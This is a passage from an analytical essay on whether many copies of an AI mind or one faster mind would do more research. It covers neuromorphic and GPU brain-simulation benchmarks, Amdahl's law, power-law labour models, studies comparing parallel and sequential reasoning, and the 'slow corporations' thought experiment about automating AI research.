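Scattered memory access is the other obstacle. A single RTX 4090 processes about 3.5 billion synaptic events a second when it runs the microcircuit at 3.7 times real time. If each synapse takes 7 bytes, as it does on the IPUs, the processing uses about 25 gigabytes a second, or 2.5% of the card's memory bandwidth. That falls within the 1 to 10% that Mishra estimated for scattered reads. Scattered reads can't fully explain the low figure, though, because the card also spends time starting and finishing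 each 27-microsecond step.

Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by putting the synapses in LineShine's fastest memory and fetching the next few before the processor needed them. Fetching further ahead made the program slower because few synapses are active in any one step, so most of the extra data went unused.

### SpiNNaker, BrainScaleS and Hala Point

Neuromorphic machines should suit these networks best, and Cannell expected that only they could combine brain scale with high speed. So far, they have only partly achieved either brain scale or high speed.

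SpiNNaker, built at the University of Manchester, links many simple, low-power processors through a network designed for spikes. Its engineers designed it to run in real time with steps of 1 millisecond. On the microcircuit, which uses shorter steps, it was at first 20 times slower than real time. A year later it reached real time with the same chips, after its programmers redistributed the synaptic work to suit this model. They used 12 boards with 48 chips each, or about 10,000 processor cores.

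That result was measured on a working network. Scientific American, citing a university statement, reported the better-known claim that SpiNNaker can perform 200 quadrillion actions simultaneously. That figure is a peak rating for the whole machine and doesn't show how fast any network would run.

BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits that behave like neurons instead of calculating what neurons would do. The circuits run about a thousand times faster than biological neurons, so any network that fits on the machine also runs at that speed, but fitting the network is difficult. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 131,072 synapses, or 256 for each neuron circuit, while a neuron in the microcircuit needs about 3,900. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the microcircuit would need more than 2,000 chips. At the same density, 100 trillion synapses would need about 760 million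 chips.

Hala Point, which Intel announced in 2024, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Intel rates it at 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and says that at full capacity it runs 20 times as fast as a human brain, or up to 200 times as fast with fewer neurons. These speeds are Intel's own ratings, not times for a standard brain model such as the microcircuit. With every neuron in use, each would have only about 110 synapses on average. Holding 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 such machines, which would then have to exchange spikes with one another.

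### How far the results apply to an artificial mind

Some of the computation in these simulations is there to make them accurate rather than to produce thought. The microcircuit's processors exchange spikes 10,000 times per second of brain time to reproduce the timing of real neurons. Cannell's recurrent network, with 10-millisecond steps, would need only 100 exchanges. An artificial mind also has no obvious need for hundreds of compartments in each neuron, or for the Digital Brain's four types of synaptic receptor.

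In other ways, the simulations are easier to run than a mind would be. None of the brain-scale runs includes learning. CerebroSim can discard its synapses and regenerate them from random numbers whenever a neuron fires. In tests on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Regeneration works because the synapses are drawn at random and never change. A mind's weights hold what it has learned, so the machine would have to store them all and fetch them. The microcircuit allows a similar shortcut. Senk and colleagues note that replacing its individual weights with averages doesn't change the standard measures of correlated activity.

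The Digital Brain is the best available check on the earlier estimate that 3,300 H100s could run a brain-scale recurrent network at about 70 times real time. The simulation ran 65 times slower than real time, about 4,500 times slower than the estimate, on 14,012 GPUs with 16 GB of memory each. Their combined memory bandwidth was about the same as that of the 3,300 H100s, if each GPU read its memory as fast as Nvidia's P100, which also has 16 GB.

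The Digital Brain takes ten steps for each one in the estimate, and its neurons produce about three times as many synaptic events per second of brain time. Together these differences slow it by a factor of about 30 at most. Updating the neurons, scattered reads, slower links and uneven loads must account for the rest of the gap. Its designers built it to match brain scans, and a team that cared only about speed could no doubt make it faster. But the result is a reason to treat 70 times real time as an upper limit that working software may fall far short of.

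IPUs seem more promising, though expensive. At the microcircuit's 75 million synapses per chip, a network of 100 trillion synapses would need about 1.3 million IPUs. Schöfmann and colleagues measured 13 nanojoules of chip energy per synaptic event. At 10^14 events a second, a brain-scale network would use 1.3 megawatts in real time, within Mishra's estimate of 60 kilowatts to 6 megawatts, and about 30 megawatts at 22.7 times real time. Whether it could reach that speed depends on how the chips exchange spikes. The microcircuit already ran more slowly on eight chips than on four, so a network spread over a million chips would probably have to simulate much more than 0.1 milliseconds of brain time between exchanges.

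## Whether many copies can replace one fast mind

GPUs can run hundreds of copies of a mind for little more than the cost of running one, while a single faster mind costs far more for the same amount of work. If the copies could finish every job as soon as the fast mind could, nobody would have a reason to pay for speed.

In 2015, Cannell expected running more copies of a mind to be almost as useful as running one copy faster, and much more useful than hiring more people. People have to teach one another, but copies of one network share their weights, so they can all learn from what any one of them experiences. Steinhardt made the same argument in 2023 and credited it to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Steinhardt calculated that a million copies working at human speed would gain about 2,500 years of experience a day.

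The opposing view is that ideas build on earlier ideas. One forum writer compared copies to a crowd that has many ideas at once and then has to wait for the tests. A fast mind tests one idea, learns from the result and has a better one next. The writer added that ten years of research clearly produces more than one year does, while a country with ten times the population doesn't clearly produce ten times the ideas. (The writer first assumed a speed-up of 30,000 and later corrected it to about 100.)

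### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the limit on dividing up work in 1967. If a share s of a job has to be done in order and N workers divide the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Suppose a job takes one person 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours go to steps that each depend on the one before. A thousand copies at human speed can split the other 900 hours of work and finish it in 0.9 hours, but the dependent steps still take them 100 hours. They finish the job about 10 times faster than the person, and a million copies would be hardly any faster. One mind at 1,000 times human speed does the whole job in an hour.

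That comparison assumes that the part of the work that must be done in order is thinking. If that part is waiting for an experiment that can't be sped up, the fast mind has to wait just as long as the copies do.

| | 100 ordered hours of thinking | 100 ordered hours of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 100.9 hours | 100.9 hours |
| One mind at 1,000 times human speed | 1 hour | 100.9 hours |

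A fast mind is better than many copies only to the extent that the job requires long chains of thought in which each step depends on the one before. When the delay comes from waiting for experiments, the two are equally good.

### How much 50 times as many researchers can do

Forecasters who model how AI might speed up AI research usually replace Amdahl's law with a power law:

research labour = speed × (number of researchers)^λ

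The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research can be divided among researchers. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers helps as much as doubling everyone's speed, and at lower values it helps less.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about AI companies by Greenblatt and Lifland, uses an exponent of about 0.7 for growth from 800 researchers to 4,000, and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. With these values, 4,000 researchers do as much work as 800 would in 3.1 times the hours, and the next fiftyfold increase multiplies that by only 3.2.

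In the forum comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a defender of the argument used an exponent of 0.4, which makes 50 times as many workers equivalent to a fivefold gain in speed. The defender called this about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. This is weak evidence for a number that affects the result so much. It also comes from human teams, which may coordinate worse than copies of one model would.

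Copies tend to think alike. Another commenter suggested that 1,000 research groups working in parallel might reach the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that somebody has solved this problem.

The power law and Amdahl's law differ most for very large numbers of copies. Under the power law with λ = 0.4, a million copies do the work of one researcher sped up 250 times. Under Amdahl's law, if 10% of the work must be done in sequence, the speedup can never exceed 10 times. A reader of the post proposed settling such disagreements with simple models of which discoveries depend on which others. Extra copies have little to do if the tree of discoveries is deep and narrow, but they can work around a slow branch if it is wide. The defender doubted that such models would add much to what is already known from economists' measurements and from how research teams divide their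 work.

Both formulas show when an owner should give up copies for speed. The table applies them to three trades from earlier sections. The fast mind is the better choice if the ordered share of the job is above the figure shown. Under the power law, it is the better choice if the exponent is below the figure shown.

| Hardware | Choice | Break-even ordered share | Break-even exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
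| Llama 3 on two H100s | 64 copies, or one 1.2 times as fast | 81% | 0.05 |
| Cannell's GPU of 2015 | 100 copies, or one 5 times as fast | 19% | 0.35 |
| Steinhardt's rule with k = 5 | 125 copies, or one 25 times as fast | 3% | 0.67 |

On two H100s, many copies are better than one fast mind for almost any job. If Steinhardt's rule held, one fast mind would be better for any job in which more than 3% of the work must be done in sequence. But the rule fails at high speeds because of communication delay, so the threshold for large models on GPUs is probably well above 3%.

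### Problems that nobody can divide

Computer scientists have a precise definition of work that has to be done in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem parallel if a circuit of reasonable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and inherently serial otherwise. Most theorists believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial, though nobody has proved it.

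Their simplest example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight fixed rules set each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. To find out whether a given cell will be on after a million steps, a computer generally has to work through the steps. More processors could check every step of a guessed history at once, but the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the length of the history.

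Liu and colleagues propose that predicting how colliding bodies will move, planning a series of decisions and answering mathematical questions are also inherently serial. If so, more parallel computing alone won't be enough to make progress on them. Even school mathematics problems have this structure, because each quantity depends on others that the solver has to work out first.

This gives some theoretical support to the view that ideas build on ideas, but it doesn't supply a value for s. The definitions concern the hardest cases of a problem as it grows very large. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most cases in practice may have a parallel solution, and that a parallel method may give a good enough approximation. Nobody has shown what share of a research project is serial in this sense.

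They also prove that, for an answer of fixed size, a well-trained diffusion model built on a fixed-depth network can solve only problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve, however many passes it makes. This is another reason not to treat Mercury's token rate as serial speed.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, calculated how often short attempts fail at a puzzle. A network of points forms two separate paths of L links each, with the labels shuffled. Given one end of a path, a model has to identify which of two other points is the far end of the same path. They assumed that a chain of thought can look up the neighbours of only one point at a time. With L − 1 look-ups, the model always finds the answer. With (L − 2)/2 or fewer, it is right exactly half the time, so a vote among a million short attempts is no more accurate than a random guess.

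A harder version of the puzzle offers a short and a long route between each junction and the next. An attempt almost always succeeds with slightly more than 2 look-ups per link of the shortest path, but does barely better than chance with fewer than about 1.5. The number of these short attempts needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Small transformers and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model showed the same pattern in tests, needing many more attempts to make up for a slightly shorter chain of thought. But the puzzle was designed to be hard to divide, so it shows what can happen rather than what usually does.

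### One long chain or several short ones

Other researchers have used ordinary test questions to compare one long chain of reasoning with several short ones of the same total length. These experiments are relevant to the choice between speed and copies because six copies can write six short chains in the time that a mind six times as fast takes to write one chain six times as long.

In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) gave five open models 3, 6 or 9 rounds of up to 4,096 tokens each. In the sequential version, each round built on the ones before. In the parallel version, the rounds were independent and the model's most common answer was taken as final. The sequential version did better in 43 of 45 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. The largest gap was on a mathematics competition, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential rounds and 30.0% with six parallel ones.

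The 4,096-token limit probably exaggerates the gap, because hard competition problems often need longer reasoning and only the sequential version could carry unfinished work into the next round. Many other gaps were small. For example, on graduate-level science questions, Kimi K2 scored 74.3% with nine sequential rounds and 73.2% with nine parallel ones.

On a task made of many dependent steps, taking a vote among many immediate answers worked far less well than reasoning before each step, though both used the same number of tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports this result for Gemma 3, a small Google model. Voting was only slightly better than giving a single immediate answer.

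In two experiments, however, parallel attempts beat longer reasoning. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), models limited to 16,000 tokens were about 22% more accurate when they ran several chains of reasoning in parallel than when the researchers made them keep thinking after they were ready to answer, and 47% more accurate than when they had to think for an exact length. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), models skipped their reasoning and wrote many direct solutions, from which a program picked the best. This beat the same models' full reasoning and took much less time.

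These results are consistent if each problem needs a chain of reasoning of some minimum length and extra length adds little. Extending a finished chain would then waste tokens that could go to another attempt. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also distinguishes longer thought within one answer from a series of complete answers, though both are often called "sequential". A faster mind could do either, or stop early and start again, so the failure of one way of using extra length isn't evidence against the value of speed.

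Teams of agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, show the same dependence on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), team results ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent's on financial analysis that divides easily to 70.0% worse on planning in which each step depends on the last. *PACE* (2026) reviews a comparison by Tran and Kiela on questions that require several linked facts. Agents that debated one another led a single agent by 7.7 percentage points with 100 tokens of thought, which was too few for either to complete its reasoning. The single agent led by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

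Dividing the work well can raise the limit considerably. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct. After about 22 calls to the model, a single agent working in sequence benefited less from further calls than from a second independent attempt. When the system split each proof into smaller goals and let its agents share their results, that point came at about 1,200 calls.

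Parallel attempts are also useful only if something can pick out the right one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the chance of a correct final answer as

P(at least one attempt is correct) × P(the selector picks a correct one, given that there is one)

Five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 problems. Running the programs on the public examples and keeping the best gave 453 correct submissions out of 500. When each model judged its own programs instead, only 376 submissions were correct, and many of the losses came from judgements that returned no usable choice. On mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 76.7% of problems in one attempt, 80.0% when it criticised and revised its answer, and 86.7% when it chose among three attempts, although the three attempts cost nearly twice as much as the revision.

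In office-style tasks, an action changes the files or accounts that the next action uses, so the agents couldn't discard a failed attempt and try again. Yang and colleagues let the copies compare plans but carry out only one. This raised Flash's success rate from 48.7% to about 51%. Having Flash stop to review its work every two steps lowered the rate to 34.4%.

The most capable systems combine both methods. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, ran 16 threads on each programming problem, and each thread wrote a solution, checked it and revised it for up to 16 rounds. The system used 7.6 million tokens per problem on average and beat GPT-5 at its high setting on 456 hard problems. At 80 tokens a second, a single thread would take 26 hours to write that many tokens. Sixteen equal threads running in parallel would take about 1.6 hours,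 but each would still have to complete up to 16 rounds in sequence.

All these tests have definite answers and take a model minutes or hours. They show that neither copies nor speed can fully replace the other, but they can't show how the balance between the two would change over a project that takes people months.

### A million copies with one set of weights

Cannell's argument for copies depends on learning, so training provides some evidence about it. At each training step, the developer's program averages the changes computed from a batch of examples and applies the average to the weights. A larger batch gives a more accurate average, so the model needs fewer steps. Beyond a size called the critical batch size, the average is already so accurate that more examples add little.

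Steinhardt relied on a rule that Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2018, which is approximately

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. A batch ten times as large reduces the number of steps by only 45%, to 1.1 times the minimum. No batch, however large, can reduce it below the minimum, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

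Steinhardt expected copies to lose little by learning together, because developers already train on batches of millions. That supports Cannell's view when the copies can collect experience independently, such as through conversations with a million customers. It supports his view less in subjects where the copies must absorb each result before they know what to try next.

Training might become more serial. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, Branwen estimates that even today's training methods stop benefiting from more GPUs at around a million, because of communication delay and Amdahl's law. He puts the chance of a shift to highly serial training below 25%. The shift could happen if, for example, developers found a way to create the single most useful example for each training step, since a large batch would then be pointless.

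The speed of one chain of steps would then determine who could train a model at all. In Branwen's example, a company whose chips run each step 50 times faster trains its model in half a year, while a rival with ordinary GPUs would need 25 years. He names Cerebras as the chipmaker best suited to this work. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes a model that already needs serial training. Memory limited the training, which gave the GPUs only very small pieces of work, and little could be done to shorten the training time.

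### The slow corporations

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote most of a post with Lifland that approaches the value of speed from the opposite direction. He asks readers to imagine a company whose researchers are much slower than today's. That company and the two others he imagines each have 10 million H100-years of total computing time.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
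| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company | World's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each 50 times as fast as a person, so each experiences 50 years of research in one calendar year.

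Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's week of work in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20 times. Someone who thinks fast AI researchers would achieve little because computing time is the limit should also think SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, which few people believe.

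By his own figures, 50 times the speed and a factor of 3.2 for the extra staff give about 160 times as much labour, before any allowance for quality. He still expects this to yield only 20 times the progress.

The best objection in the comments is that SlowCorp lacks tools suited to its balance of people and machines. It has 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and nobody today would know how to use them. Its runs would also have to finish within a week, which is less time than a normal large training run takes. If AI research had always had so few people and so many chips, the field would have developed different methods, such as automated searches over thousands of settings. A SlowCorp with those methods would do much better than the one Greenblatt describes, which has to start from today's. The failure that readers imagine is therefore partly due to the wrong tools, and that part doesn't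 imply a matching gain for AutomatedCorp.

Greenblatt had considered a version of this objection, using the example of a farm that grows much less wheat with a hundredth of the water it needs but not much more with a hundred times as much. He doubted that AI research was so finely balanced, because the computing power used in it had grown more than ten-million-fold in 12 years without making either people or chips useless.

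Another critic replied that this history doesn't settle the matter, because the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models may limit progress, and that number hasn't grown. Researchers often publish ideas that work in small models and fail in large ones. Nobody could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on a model as weak as GPT-2. A defender answered that fast researchers could deliberately build a smaller model. Using 1,000 times less training computation would set them back the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, but they could run many experiments at that model's full size. The critic agreed that this strategy was plausible.

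I find no experiment that decides between them, so the factor of 20 remains a guess.

### Waiting for machines and people

AutomatedCorp's fast researchers have one H100-year of computing to run experiments for each year of thought, while NormalCorp's researchers have 2,500. Ten million copies at human speed would face the same shortage, because they would do the same amount of thinking with the same chips.

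Long experiments slow down only the fast minds. A training run that takes a week of calendar time lasts almost a year for a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a person. If a human researcher spends half the working day thinking and half waiting for results, thinking infinitely fast would only double the pace, unless the fast mind found useful work to do while it waited.

A fast mind could choose better experiments while it waits for the results of earlier ones, but one commenter suspected that the returns diminish quickly. Judgement about what to try comes mostly from seeing how earlier experiments turned out. Speed should therefore help most in subjects such as pure mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds.

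Human decisions cause a similar delay. Steinhardt guessed that a model in 2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it. Suppose the limit is three eight-hour days, or 24 hours of work, and each review takes a person an hour. A model at 5 times human speed works for 4.8 hours and then waits an hour, so its overall speed-up is about 4. A model at 125 times human speed works for less than 12 minutes before each hour's wait, so its overall speed-up is about 20, which is still higher than the slower model's but only about a sixth of what it would be without review.

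### Copies and speed in the forecasts

Steinhardt's forecast of 1.8 million years of work doesn't depend on how fast each copy runs, which affects only how soon the copies finish. He based it on the computing power needed to train a model, which the developer can then use to run copies. Training GPT-3 took as much computation as 900 billion forward passes, enough for about 3,400 years of inner speech. He projected the same ratio forward to 2030 to get his forecast, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million years.

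*How much is 1.8 million years of work?* estimates that doing that much work in the 2.4 months Steinhardt expected the copies to need would take about 40 million people working normal hours, more than all the world's software engineers. Even the 2,500 years of learning a day that he expected from a million copies is more than ten times what all AI researchers together put in. A commenter objected that learning may come to be limited by serial thinking time, after which more copies wouldn't help, and that real experiments may not get faster. The author asked which subjects this would apply to, having heard only vague claims about some mathematical problems.

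Greenblatt's 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed are close to the figures in AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Lifland co-wrote. Those copies would do about as much thinking as 10 million people, and Steinhardt's 1.8 million copies at five times human speed would do about as much as 9 million. The two forecasts have similar totals and differ mainly in the number of copies and their speed. The next table uses the power law to compare each forecast with NormalCorp's 4,000 human researchers. It also includes a case in which Cannell is right and every copy runs at human speed.

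| Workforce | Labour at λ = 0.3 | Labour at λ = 0.4 | Labour at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million copies at human speed | 10 | 23 | 240 |
| 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed | 31 | 58 | 360 |
| 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed | 160 | 240 | 770 |

The fast workforce does 16 times as much research as the one at human speed if the work divides badly among workers (an exponent of 0.3), but only about three times as much if it divides well (an exponent of 0.7). Even with an exponent of 0.3, though, the copies running at human speed do ten times as much as the human staff.

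These figures measure labour, and progress rises more slowly because computing is limited. Greenblatt guesses that 160 times as much labour would make progress 20 times as fast. If the same relationship held for smaller increases, 10 times as much labour would make progress about four times as fast. His conclusion that a year of such research would bring at least three further years of AI progress requires a speed-up of more than 20, so it depends heavily on fast minds, whereas a milder acceleration does not.

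The factor of 50 only requires each copy to think at most 17 times as fast as a person, because it also includes a factor of 3 for AI researchers working day and night and something more for better coordination. Measured as inner speech, 17 times human speed is about 130 tokens a second. That is faster than the leading models of November 2026 run in ordinary service, but within the advertised range of their fast modes. This assumes that the models need no more words than a person does.

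Size is a more serious constraint. Greenblatt imagines each fast researcher running on about 10 H100s. Together these hold 800 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of what a brain-scale network would need at one byte per weight. The scenario therefore works only if a model far smaller than the brain can match the best human researchers.
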